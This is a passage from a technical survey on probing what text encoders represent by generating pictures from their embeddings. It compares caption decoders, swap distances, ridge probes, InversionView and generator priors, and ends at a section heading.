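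For negation, the decoder's results can be compared directly with pictures, because Cai and colleagues generated images from two of the encoders that Kamath and colleagues tested. On the three kinds of one-object negation prompt, the decoder recovered an average of 10.7% of prompts from the original CLIP ViT-B/32 and 6.1% from NegCLIP. In the picture test, NegCLIP did better than the original CLIP. The decoder has to output the word "not" to be correct, while a picture only has to show the right objects.

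Text tests and pictures agree better when the tests cover many kinds of content. Li and colleagues compared encoders' scores on their text-only benchmark with the quality of images from generators trained on those encoders, and found a strong positive correlation. The multilingual relative of T5 scored 44.60% on the text benchmark, and its generator scored 54.67 on GenAI-Bench, which tests how well images match their prompts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53.05%, and its generator scored 71.15. But these generators weren't frozen, so the correlation might be weaker in a probe that uses a frozen one.

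### Swapping two colours

A simpler test needs no decoder. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, measured how far a text encoder's vector moves when two colours in a caption are swapped, as in "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". Lo made 675 such pairs of captions from ten objects and six colours, and ran them through the text encoders of 18 existing models.

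All vectors had length 1, so the distance between two of them could range from 0 to 2. The average distance between swapped captions was 0.293 for CLIP ViT-L/14, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The averages for the other models ranged from 0.195 to 0.321.

This distance limits how well a model like CLIP can choose between the captions. CLIP scores an image by its cosine similarity to each caption, and the two scores can't differ by more than the distance between the caption vectors. Lo tested this on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model has to prefer an image's true caption to a slightly altered one. Across 14 models and 66,598 decisions, accuracy rose from 58% for the closest tenth of caption pairs to 93% for the farthest tenth. Average distance for each of the five kinds of alteration also correlated with accuracy at 0.99, though that is only five data points.

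There is also a trade-off between separating swapped captions and recognising paraphrases. A search engine should treat "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue dog and a red car" as the same description, but not "a blue car and a red dog", which contains the same words. An encoder that ignores word order handles the paraphrase perfectly but can't detect the swap. To do both, an encoder has to represent which colour goes with which noun.

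Lo turns this into a limit. Let t be the vector of a neutral caption, "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue", and suppose both coloured captions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ with it. For either caption's vector x,

‖x − t‖² = 2 − 2⟨x, t⟩ ≤ 2δ

Each caption is then at most √(2δ) from t, so the two are at most 2√(2δ) apart. The more tightly an encoder groups all texts about a car, a dog, red and blue, the less it can separate the two scenes.

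Existing encoders are far from this limit. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average limit is 1.131, and the actual distance is 26% of it. Across all 18 models, the share is between 25% and 35%. Lo therefore attributes the gap to training. A batch of web captions almost never includes a swapped version of one of its own captions, so telling the two apart barely reduces the training loss. NegCLIP, which was fine-tuned with swapped captions, increased the distance from 0.237 to 0.320 and the accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 61% to 76%. Its fine-tuning data also differed from CLIP's original data in other ways, so the swaps may not explain the whole gain.

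For nested descriptions, Lo proves a further limit for an idealised encoder that combines b parts at each level by adding and normalising their vectors. Swapping two parts at depth D lowers the cosine similarity by only 2/bᴰ, or a quarter for two parts and three levels. In simulations with 512 numbers per vector, the difference could be distinguished from noise only down to the second level. Real encoders may not build their vectors this way.

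A linear adapter can separate captions with similar vectors better than cosine similarity can. If the vectors are h₁ and h₂, the prompt vectors differ by W(h₁ − h₂), and W can stretch the direction in which h₁ and h₂ differ. This is consistent with the success of the linear classifiers. But the ridge penalty may shrink the difference instead. If swapped captions give the same picture, comparing their distance before and after the adapter would help show whether this happened.

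All these tests use one pooled vector, while Stable Diffusion receives one vector per token. *TIE* (2026) reports that CLIP's final token vectors alone give no clear measure of how strongly a colour is tied to its noun. Attention in the encoder's first layer separated related from unrelated pairs of words with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell to 0.648 after the researchers removed the effect of distance between the words, which matters because adjectives usually stand next to their nouns.

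Blocking attention to the attribute affected the generated images more in the first layer than in later layers, which supports the idea that the first layer matters. In *Diffusion Lens*, by contrast, correct combinations appeared only in pictures from later layers. Both results could be right if the encoder starts to link the words early but takes several more layers to put the link into a form the generator can draw.

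### Attributes that people rated

Ridge regression on an object's vector can also predict what people think about the object. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) used 1,000 nouns, such as "bear", with human ratings on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is the median of at least three people's answers.

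They prompted Stable Diffusion with each noun and, for every attribute, fitted a separate probe at each CLIP layer and each of 50 denoising steps. They tested the probes on nouns outside the training set and compared the errors with those for randomly shuffled ratings.

The average error was lowest after CLIP's last layer, significantly lower than anywhere in the image network. This fits the *Diffusion Lens* pictures, in which rare animals were drawn correctly only from the top layers. Even in the finished compressed image, 99.74% of the probes beat chance. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the meaning and the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder.

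The comparison between layers supports a weaker conclusion, because a linear probe on an image grid reads fixed positions. If the bear stands on the left in one picture and on the right in another, the probe may detect it less reliably even though both pictures clearly show a bear. The attributes are therefore easier to read from CLIP's vectors, but the pictures may have lost little of the content.

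Physical attributes, such as having corners, had larger errors on average than non-physical ones, such as whether people love the object. This is surprising for an image generator. But the error is measured in rating points, so it also depends on how much the ratings vary. If nearly every noun scores 1 on an attribute, a probe that always predicts 1 will have a small error without detecting the attribute.

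On CLIP's output, the probes for four attributes failed the comparison with shuffled ratings at least once: being a person, having a specific gender, having feathers and being dense. Almost all the nouns had the same rating for each of the first three, which makes a regression unreliable. One picture of an owl would show the feathers that such a probe misses. Density ratings varied more, and Braunstein and colleagues suggest that captions seldom mention density. A picture wouldn't show how dense or dangerous the owl is either.

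### Testing text-only models on photographs

A language model may have learned what a zebra looks like from written descriptions. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues tested this in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024), using a design close to the picture probe. They trained a linear map from a frozen language model's vectors into the vector space of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder that learned from images without captions. They then classified each photograph by picking the class whose mapped text vector was closest to the photograph's vector.

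The training and test classes never overlapped, so the map couldn't memorise the right answer for "zebra". As a control, Ruthardt and colleagues replaced the text vectors with arbitrary codes, one per class. The table gives average accuracy on unseen classes across four collections of photographs, with class names as the text:

| Source of the class vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes | 4.5% |
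| BERT-Large | 14.2% |
| SentenceT5-XXL | 36.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42.8% |

In a wider comparison, CLIP's text encoder scored 46.7%, and the best model trained only on text scored 44.9%. Models that did better in this comparison also tended to score higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.768 without the Phi-3 models and 0.523 with them. Phi-3's developers heavily filtered its training text and added synthetic text.

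The models in the table differ in size and training data as well as in design, so Ruthardt and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same size and training data, one trained to predict the next token and the other to fill in gaps. The next-token models scored 2.7 points higher on average.

The control shows that the language models' vectors contain useful information about the unseen classes, but that information may not be about appearance. If a model places "zebra" near "horse" because both are grazing animals, the map will send "zebra" towards photographs of horses, which may be enough to choose correctly among a few dozen classes. A generated picture is a stricter test because it would have to show the stripes.

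The rankings from photographs and pictures differ on CLIP. Its text encoder ranks above every text-only model here but came last in the comparison by Qin and colleagues. Both rankings also depend on the space the vectors are mapped into, so neither measures only what an encoder contains.

Knowledge of single objects didn't extend to relations. Ruthardt and colleagues trained a larger, nonlinear adapter on 8.5 million captioned images and tested it on Winoground, which has pairs of captions with the same words in different orders. The system matched both captions to the right images in only 12.5% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing. This agrees with the poor caption recovery for relations, although the image vectors may also have lacked the necessary detail.

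### Which inputs give the same vector?

Caption recovery looks for one correct text, but an embedding that has lost some information fits many texts equally well. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the content of an activation, meaning a vector inside a network, as the set of inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If f(x) is the vector for input x, and z is the vector under study, the set is

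B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

The researcher chooses the distance D and the threshold ε. If all the sentences in the set have John as their subject and nothing else in common, the vector encodes only that the subject is John.

Nobody can list all possible sentences, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to propose inputs from z, adding noise for variety. They then run each proposal through the original network and keep those within the threshold. This removes proposals that don't fit the vector, but the proposals may still leave out some inputs that do.

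In one experiment, a small network counted how often a chosen letter occurred in a string. At one point in the network, the set contained only strings in which "g" was the chosen letter and occurred three times. In the next layer, it also contained strings with three of another letter, such as "c" or "m", so the network had kept the count but mostly dropped the letter. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing activations and observing how the network's answer changed. *InverseScope* extends the approach to language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

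An easier version searches existing captions. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) finds the two MS-COCO captions closest to a query's embedding and shows their photographs. A generator can't add details to these photographs, but the search can only find scenes that someone has already photographed.

The same idea can help interpret a picture probe. A researcher generates 50 pictures from one embedding, using different seeds, and looks for features that stay constant, since the embedding may encode them. For "a dog on a beach", all 50 pictures might show a dog and sand, while the breed and the weather change because the embedding doesn't specify them. With 95% confidence, a feature that appears in all n pictures is absent for fewer than 3/n of all seeds, which is 6% for 50 pictures.

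This rule can fail in both directions. A feature may stay constant because the generator adds it to every picture, and strong guidance can reduce variety further. An embedding may also encode that the cat is on the left, but if the generator doesn't use position, the cat will move from picture to picture.

Sometimes the constant is a relation that can't be seen in any single feature. In a network that adds three-digit numbers, Huang and colleagues found a set in which two digits varied but always added to 9, as in 7 + 2 and 6 + 3. Similarly, for "one of the two dogs is asleep", the sleeping dog may be on the left or the right, but the number of sleeping dogs stays at one. A researcher who checks each dog separately would wrongly conclude that the embedding contains no information about sleep.

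Pictures also lack InversionView's final check, because a text encoder can't take a picture as input. A researcher could have another model caption each picture, run the captions through the target encoder and measure how far the resulting embeddings are from the original. A large distance could mean that the picture misrepresents the embedding, but it could also come from a poor caption.

### What each method detects and costs

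The swap distance is the easiest check to run first, since it needs no training and can immediately show that an encoder barely separates two texts.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures through a linear adapter | Visible content that nobody listed in advance | Abstract content, and anything the generator can't draw | Captions to train the adapter, then dozens of denoising steps for each of many pictures |
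| Caption decoder | Exact wording, including order, number and negation | Information that the decoder hasn't learned to use | Training T5-large on three million captions, with four 48-gigabyte graphics cards |
| Swap distance | Whether two chosen texts get different vectors | What the difference means, and whether another model can use it | Three short captions for each of 675 cases, with no training |
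| Ridge probes of ratings | Listed attributes, including abstract ones | Attributes without ratings, or with almost the same rating for every noun | At least 687,000 individual human ratings |
| Linear map to image vectors | Whether the names of unseen classes match the right photographs | Whether a match reflects appearance or general similarity | Labelled photographs and access to two frozen models |
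| InversionView | Visible or abstract content, and what the vector leaves open | Inputs unlike those the decoder was trained on | Training a decoder, then examining samples by hand |

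## When does the picture show something the encoder did not supply?

A probe's pictures can't carry more information about a text than its embedding does. Let T be a property of the text, such as which animal does the chasing, and let E be the embedding, Z the random seed and X the picture. The adapter and the generator stay fixed, so E and Z fully determine X. If the choice of seed has nothing to do with the text, then

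I(T; X) ≤ I(T; E, Z) = I(T; E)

where I(T; X) is the number of bits that X gives about T. The inequality holds because computing X from E and Z can't add information about T, and the equality holds because the seed contains none. Pimentel and colleagues apply the same principle, the data-processing inequality, to text probes. If an encoder gives "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" the same embedding, no number of pictures will reveal which sentence produced them.

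The condition on the seeds is easy to break. Suppose the generator ignores word order and shows the dog as the chaser in half of its pictures. A researcher who makes ten pictures for each sentence and keeps the best one has a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, chance of ending up with a correct picture. The extra information comes from the researcher, who has read the sentence. Tuning the guidance weight separately for each text has a similar effect.

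The limit also applies only to averages over many texts, so a single picture can be right even when the embedding contains nothing relevant. If a cat chases a mouse in 95 of 100 test sentences and a mouse chases a cat in the other five, a generator that always draws the cat as the chaser is right 95% of the time, even though its pictures give zero bits of information about which animal is the chaser in the sentence.

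### Right by default

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) illustrates the weakness of models like CLIP with the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". If a text encoder kept only the words "horse", "eating" and "grass", without their order, the generator would still draw the first caption correctly, because pictures of grass eating a horse are extremely rare in its training data. The correct picture is evidence that the embedding contains the three words, but not that it records which one eats the other.

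According to the same study, language models could often answer questions about images without seeing them, as GPT-J did in the LiMBeR experiments. Text probes can also succeed from word identity alone. When Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT's vectors gave more information than context-free word vectors in only five.

The generator prior can also supply a single attribute. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a wedding cake, which may always come out tall, tiered and white. If a probe draws a white cake for "a white wedding cake", the picture is almost no evidence that the embedding contains "white".

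In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such defaults contribute. They wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: a neutral one, one that adds a stereotypical attribute and one that adds its opposite. For example, the neutral prompt "a person sprinting on a track field" doesn't specify the person's race, but the other two prompts do. They generated three pictures per prompt with the open generator Qwen-Image and had a vision-language model judge which attribute each picture showed. The neutral prompts produced the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%.

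In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image fulfilled 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for the opposite. The 54% is more informative for anyone using pictures as evidence, because the opposite attribute never appeared without a request, so the added word almost certainly caused it. The word requesting the stereotype may have had no effect, since the neutral prompt already produced the stereotype every time. These figures don't describe ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues selected scenes where Qwen-Image tended towards the stereotype, which were only about a third of their 4,705 candidates.

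A generator can produce a polished picture even from input it cannot interpret. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that Midjourney, a commercial generator, returned the same few motifs for dissimilar prompts containing unknown terms. One was a solitary woman in front of a romantic landscape. The motifs persisted across seeds. Adding a style to the prompt changed their appearance but not their subject, while including a known concept overrode them.

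A badly fitted adapter could trigger similar defaults by producing vectors unlike any the generator was trained on. Comparing pictures for unrelated texts would expose the problem. If "a dog on a beach" and "an invoice from a plumber" both produce a woman in a landscape, the woman came from neither text. Making 50 pictures from one embedding and looking for constant features wouldn't reveal this, because a default motif is constant too.

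### Drawing both directions

A stricter test uses a reversible minimal pair, two sentences with the same words in swapped roles, each describing a scene the generator could draw. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) collected such pairs for ten actions, including chasing, riding and feeding. Each pair has a frequent direction, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and a rare one. They generated pictures for both directions and used VQAScore, an automatic scorer, to rate how well each picture matched the requested sentence and its reverse.

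Subtracting the rare direction's score from the frequent direction's score shows which way the pictures lean. The table gives this difference in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Generator | Lean when the prompt asks for the frequent direction | Lean when the prompt asks for the rare direction | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 26.3 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
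| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| AuraFlow2 | 23.6 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| DALL-E 3 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 11.7 |

Every generator was biased towards the frequent direction, even when the prompt described the rare one. For Stable Diffusion XL, reversing the prompt changed almost nothing, so its good scores on frequent scenes are poor evidence that it used the word order. Part of the bias may come from VQAScore, a trained model that could give common sentences higher scores. This affects the last column less, because a constant bias in the scorer cancels out.

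Malakouti and Kovashka report that the generators fail to draw a mouse chasing a cat but succeed with a mouse chasing a boy. They attribute the failure to the many training images of cats chasing mice. A generator can also fail in one direction when both scenes seem plausible to a person. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL-E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly in 21 of 30 pictures but did far worse with a cat chasing a dog. Before using a pair in a probe, a researcher should therefore check that the generator can draw both directions with its native encoder.

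If the probe draws both directions correctly, the generator prior can't explain the result on its own, because it can't favour both. With the same seed, identical embeddings would produce the same picture twice. With different seeds, a generator that ignores the sentence and shows the dog as the chaser with probability p would get both pictures right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The chance of it getting five pairs right is less than one in a thousand.

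Correct pairs therefore show that the embedding distinguishes the two sentences, but this is a weak requirement. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard left-to-right language models almost surely give any two different prompts different vectors at the last token. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one, and this remains true after training by gradient descent.

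Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Since the proof covers random weights, even an untrained model gives "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" different vectors. It is therefore unremarkable if the picture changes when the sentence does. Evidence that the encoder supplied who chases whom requires the correct animal to be chasing in both pictures, across enough sentence pairs to rule out luck.

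### When the generator works out the relation

Even a long run of correct pairs doesn't prove that the encoder computed who is chasing whom. The information limit doesn't account for how easy the information is to use, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that processing can make information easier to use without adding any. An encoder that records only each word and its position keeps everything needed to identify the chaser. If the generator can identify the chaser from that record, the picture will be correct.

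Spingarn and colleagues tested this by removing context from the text vectors. To replace the vector at "red" in "a red cube", they collected unrelated captions in which "red" was also the second token, ran them through the encoder and averaged the vectors at that token. The average keeps information about the word and its position but not about the cube. When the tokeniser split a word, such as "cube", they used only captions containing the whole word, so that its pieces still appeared together. They filled the remaining positions with the embedding of an empty text and gave the result to the frozen generator without an adapter.

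The captions came from two large collections, and a language model wrote extra sentences for rarer tokens and for split words. Spingarn and colleagues ran the test on three generators: Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein. They scored the pictures with GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions:

| Generator and text vectors | Two objects | Relative position | Colours on the right objects | Overall |
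|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, full | 82.6 | 27.8 | 52.0 | 66.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, position-tagged words | 77.5 | 23.8 | 49.8 | 63.9 |
| FLUX.1, full | 90.4 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 70.4 |
| FLUX.1, position-tagged words | 88.8 | 36.3 | 55.1 | 70.7 |
| FLUX.2, full | 92.7 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 82.3 |
| FLUX.2, position-tagged words | 58.9 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 71.3 |

FLUX.1 did as well without context as with it, and Stable Diffusion 3 scored about two points lower overall without it. All three generators could also draw reversible pairs from these vectors, such as a white box on a black box and a black box on a white one. So colours on the right objects, particularly in FLUX.1's pictures, are not evidence that the text encoder linked each colour to its noun.

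Spingarn and colleagues describe the results as on par with the full vectors, but FLUX.2 lost eleven points. Its largest loss, on drawing two objects, is surprising because the new vectors still represent both objects. One possible reason is that averaging produces vectors unlike those FLUX.2 was trained on, in which case the loss overstates how much the model depends on context.

Direct comparisons gave similar results. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared pictures made from position-tagged words with pictures made from the full vectors for the GenEval prompts. It rated the picture from position-tagged words at least as good in 69% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3, 74% for FLUX.1 and 67% for FLUX.2, and the picture from the full vectors at least as good in 74%, 82% and 97%. In a study with 25 people and 30 of these prompts, participants saw no significant advantage in 60% of cases,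 preferred the full vectors in 25% and preferred the position-tagged words in 14%.

Position mattered most for long prompts. With descriptions of about 400 words, the pictures FLUX.1 made from position-tagged words were at least as good as the originals in 57% of cases, but in only 19.4% when the vectors contained no position information. The method worked badly for prompts that ask for written text in the picture, where the rate was 24% to 37%. Spingarn and colleagues link this to quotation marks, which change the vector of the word they enclose.

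### Older generators depend more on the encoder

The three generators in this test use a transformer as their image network, so attention connects all parts of the image. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, which relies mainly on convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring positions) at several resolutions. When Spingarn and colleagues gave position-tagged words to two U-Net generators, the pictures were at least as good as the originals in only 0.2% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL.

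They conclude that U-Nets depend on the text encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers can do this without it. But the pictures didn't match their prompts at all, which missing relations alone can't explain. A generator that receives "dog" and "beach" without context should still produce a dog and some sand. The averaged vectors may have been too short or too unusual for these generators. The U-Nets and transformers also use different text encoders, so the image network isn't the only difference between the two groups.

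A smaller experiment removes the difference in encoders. Spingarn and colleagues made 10,000 tiny pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". They used these to train a U-Net and a transformer, each with 30 million weights and the same frozen T5 encoder. After training on full vectors, both networks received position-tagged words instead. The transformer's pictures were at least as good as those from full vectors in 67.56% of cases, compared with 26.27% for the U-Net.

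This is better evidence that the type of image network matters, though it comes from one small artificial task. It suggests that, in a probe, a correct reversible pair from a U-Net such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 is stronger evidence about what the encoder did than the same pair from FLUX.1. But a U-Net may fail when the encoder supplies the words and their order without already encoding the relation between them.

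### Generators trained on random vectors

A generator can learn to draw relations even when its text vectors contain no learned knowledge of language. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained transformers from scratch on pictures of a red shape and a blue shape in one of eight spatial relations. In place of a text encoder's output, some of the transformers received a fixed random vector for each token, added to a standard code for the token's position. Others received the random vectors without positions, or the output of T5 or CLIP.

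The table gives the share of correct pictures for the largest model of each kind. The last column uses prompts with "the" added before the second object, as in "red square is above the blue circle".

| Text vectors | Right shapes | Right colour on each shape | Right relation | Right relation with added "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with position | 87.7% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Random, without position | 85.9% | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
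| T5 | 85.7% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 80.6% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |

Random vectors with positions did slightly better than T5. Without positions, the generator received an unordered set of words, so it could draw a square and a circle, but its input didn't specify which was red or which went above the other. It got the colors right by chance about half the time, and placing the shapes by chance halved the score again.

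Wang and colleagues traced how the generator solved the task with random vectors and positions. One attention head in an early layer reads the relation word and marks the part of the canvas where the first object belongs. A head in a later layer fills the marked region with the shape named in the prompt. Switching off the first head's attention to the relation words reduced accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while switching off other heads hardly affected it.

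With T5, the generator learned a different method. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector of the second shape word, so in "red square is above blue circle" the generator could get "above" from the vector for "circle". Hiding the relation word made little difference, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on relations by 50%. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the "lower left" direction from that word's vector and adding the "lower right" direction, which moved the objects accordingly.

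A correct picture of a red square above a blue circle therefore looks the same whether T5 or the generator combined the words. The extra "the" revealed the difference because it changed T5's vector for the second shape, which moved the objects towards the wrong places. It could not change the random vectors, since they don't depend on the surrounding words.

These results seem to conflict with those of Spingarn and colleagues, whose transformers performed well without T5's context. The training captions may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used few sentence patterns, which made the second shape's vector a reliable shortcut, while commercial generators train on far more varied text. A probe's generator is frozen, so it can't learn a new method for the target encoder the way these generators did for theirs. But if it can already combine words by position, the adapter only has to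 supply the words and their positions.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to separate the two contributions. The method measures what a representation adds to a simpler baseline that the probe also receives. Position-tagged words are a natural baseline for pictures of relations, and even a plain comparison of scores is informative. The full vectors score 17.3 points higher than position-tagged words at putting colours on the right objects in FLUX.2, but no higher in FLUX.1.

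### What the adapter adds

An adapter trained on sunny photographs may add a blue sky to every beach, and regression on captions alone can have a similar effect. Suppose one entry of the native vectors is 1 when a caption mentions sunshine and 0 otherwise. In the training captions, 80% of those about beaches mention sunshine, compared with 10% of the rest. The target encoder records only whether the text is about a beach, as h = 1 or h = 0. The least-squares adapter is then

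c = 0.1 + 0.7h

For "a beach", the adapter outputs 0.8, most of the way to the value for a caption that mentions sunshine, though neither the text nor its embedding contains anything about the weather. The weight of 0.7 comes from a correlation in the training captions. The offset of 0.1 adds a little sunshine for every text, and guidance can make it more visible. The information limit still holds, because the sunny sky conveys only that the text is about a beach.

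In the extreme case, the target encoder's vectors don't help predict the native ones at all. With enough captions, regression then gives every text the same prompt, the average of the native vectors in the training set, and the generator still draws something from it. A researcher can feed this average to the generator directly, and should be suspicious of any feature that appears both in the resulting pictures and in the probe's. Studies that decode pictures from brain scans with a linear map and a frozen generator face the same problem.

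When the adapter is trained through the generator, even the length of a caption can affect the picture. If the longer training captions usually accompany photographs of crowded streets, a long sentence about an empty desert might produce a crowd.

### Small changes that draw something else

An adapter might not need to change the prompt vectors much to add unrelated content. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, studied word vectors that researchers tune so that a frozen model draws a new object. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 eight pictures of an object, such as a sombrero, and used the denoising loss to adjust the vectors standing for it in the prompt. Each search began at the vector of an ordinary word, such as "strawberry", and had to stay close to it:

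‖v − a‖ ≤ δ · D

Here v is the tuned vector, a is the vector of the starting word, "strawberry", and D is the distance from a to the nearest other word. With δ = 0.5, v is at most D/2 from "strawberry" and at least D/2 from every other word, so "strawberry" remains the closest word to v.

The search still succeeded, and results stopped improving at about δ = 0.5 across 40 objects, ten starting words for each object and three kinds of model. An unrelated starting word worked as well as the object's own name. A vector whose nearest word is "cat" could make Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Trabucco and colleagues compare these vectors to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a large and unexpected change in a model's output.

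The finding calls for caution with adapters trained with an image loss, because this loss rewards any vector that lowers the error, whether or not it resembles a native one. Even if the adapter's output for some text lies closest to CLIP's vector for "cat", the picture may not show a cat. A clear picture of a vase may also come from an embedding that contained nothing like "vase", only an incidental feature that the adapter learned to turn into a vase.

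There are two reasons to expect the problem to be milder in a probe. First, Trabucco and colleagues changed the word vectors that enter the text encoder, and the effect arose mainly in the encoder's final layers. When they cut the encoder short, Stable Diffusion drew the strawberry instead of the sombrero. A probe's adapter replaces the encoder's output, so its vectors skip those layers, though the experiment doesn't show whether the image network is equally easy to redirect. Second, Trabucco and colleagues could tune vectors separately for each object, whereas an adapter uses the same W and b for every text. With many varied training captions, the adapter has much less freedom to find a special vector for each one.

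Regression on native vectors should be safer still, because it pulls the output towards vectors that real captions produce. For adapters trained on images, a researcher could adapt a transfer experiment by Trabucco and colleagues. They fitted linear maps between the word vectors of Stable Diffusion, an object detector and an image classifier, using more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fitting worked almost as well after the transfer, but tuned vectors lost much of their effect. To check an adapter, the researcher could fit a linear map between the prompt spaces of two generators and pass the adapter's output through it. If the second generator draws the dog but not the crowd, the crowd probably depends on a peculiarity of the first.

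## When does the picture leave out what the encoder holds?

The information limit works in one direction only. With C for the adapter's output,

I(T; X) ≤ I(T; C) ≤ I(T; E)

A picture can contain much less about the text than the embedding does, because the adapter and the generator can both lose information. A wrong picture is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks something.

Stable Diffusion 3 gets only 27.8% of GenEval's position prompts right even with its own text encoders. Suppose a probe built on it does equally well when the target encoder records the relation, and is right 5% of the time by luck when it doesn't. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, one wrong picture raises the probability that the encoder lacks the relation from 50% to only

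0.95 / (0.95 + 0.72) = 57%

If one picture were correct, the probability that the encoder records the detail would rise to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.05), or about 85%. Additional wrong pictures add little evidence if the same fault in the adapter causes them all.

### Losses before the generator

A linear adapter can't extract content that the encoder stores in a non-linear form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric rings. A simple version is the vector (x, y) = (r cos θ, r sin θ), where the radius r is the position and the angle θ varies evenly and independently of r. The average vector is (0, 0) for every r, so the best linear prediction of r is a constant, even though √(x² + y²) recovers r exactly.

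Encoders seem to rarely store grammar this way. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) compared linear and non-linear probes on three sentence encoders. On one of them, MiniLM, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 0.89 accuracy, compared with 0.94 for a non-linear probe.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for the content of function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its internal state. Of 72 combinations of model and task, only five needed a non-linear probe, and every method failed on another five. For object colours, the non-linear probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses in 82% to 88% of cases. But it did at least as well on a control task with random labels, so its accuracy is not evidence that the vectors encode the colours.

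Regression onto the native encoder can remove content that the target encoder stores linearly. Even a perfect regression makes the adapter output exactly CLIP's vectors, so the pictures repeat every mistake that Stable Diffusion makes with CLIP. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, measured how much other prompt vectors could improve the pictures. For prompts such as "a red book and a yellow table", they froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adjusted the prompt vectors to reduce the denoising error on good pictures of the scene. An automatic score for correct colours rose from 0.36 to 0.75, and the score for shapes from 0.36 to 0.59.

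Zarei and colleagues also trained a linear map on CLIP's output through the frozen generator, the same design as the picture probe but with the native encoder as its target. They report a 16.18% improvement in the colour score, so CLIP's vectors evidently hold some colour information that the generator doesn't normally use. However, their map combines each token with its neighbours, so it could also learn to attach a colour to the noun beside it.

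CLIP's pooled vectors contain this information too. The linear classifiers in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* were 99% to 100% accurate on new combinations, but CLIP was right only 50% to 56% of the time when matching an image to one of two captions with swapped attributes.

A smaller regression error doesn't guarantee better pictures. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, found that adapters trained to minimise embedding error improved the fit, but a 2.7 percentage point rise in the rate of correct colours came from changing the generator's cross-attention. They used only six prompts, so the result needs repeating.

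The adapter may also keep the content but output vectors unlike any prompt the generator has seen. The resulting picture can look flawless and still be wrong. In the T5-based generator of Wang and colleagues, the extra "the" left the shapes and colours intact but changed the offset between the two objects by an average of 33 pixels horizontally and 24 vertically, on a canvas 128 pixels wide. Noisy prompts predicted from brain scans pose a similar problem.

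A researcher can check for unfamiliar vectors by computing

D² = (c − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − μ)

where c is an adapter output, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the native vectors. For native vectors of 768 numbers, D² averages 768. A much larger average for the adapter means that its outputs lie outside the usual range, and a much smaller one means that regression has pulled them towards the mean.

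### What the generator can't draw, and what no picture can show

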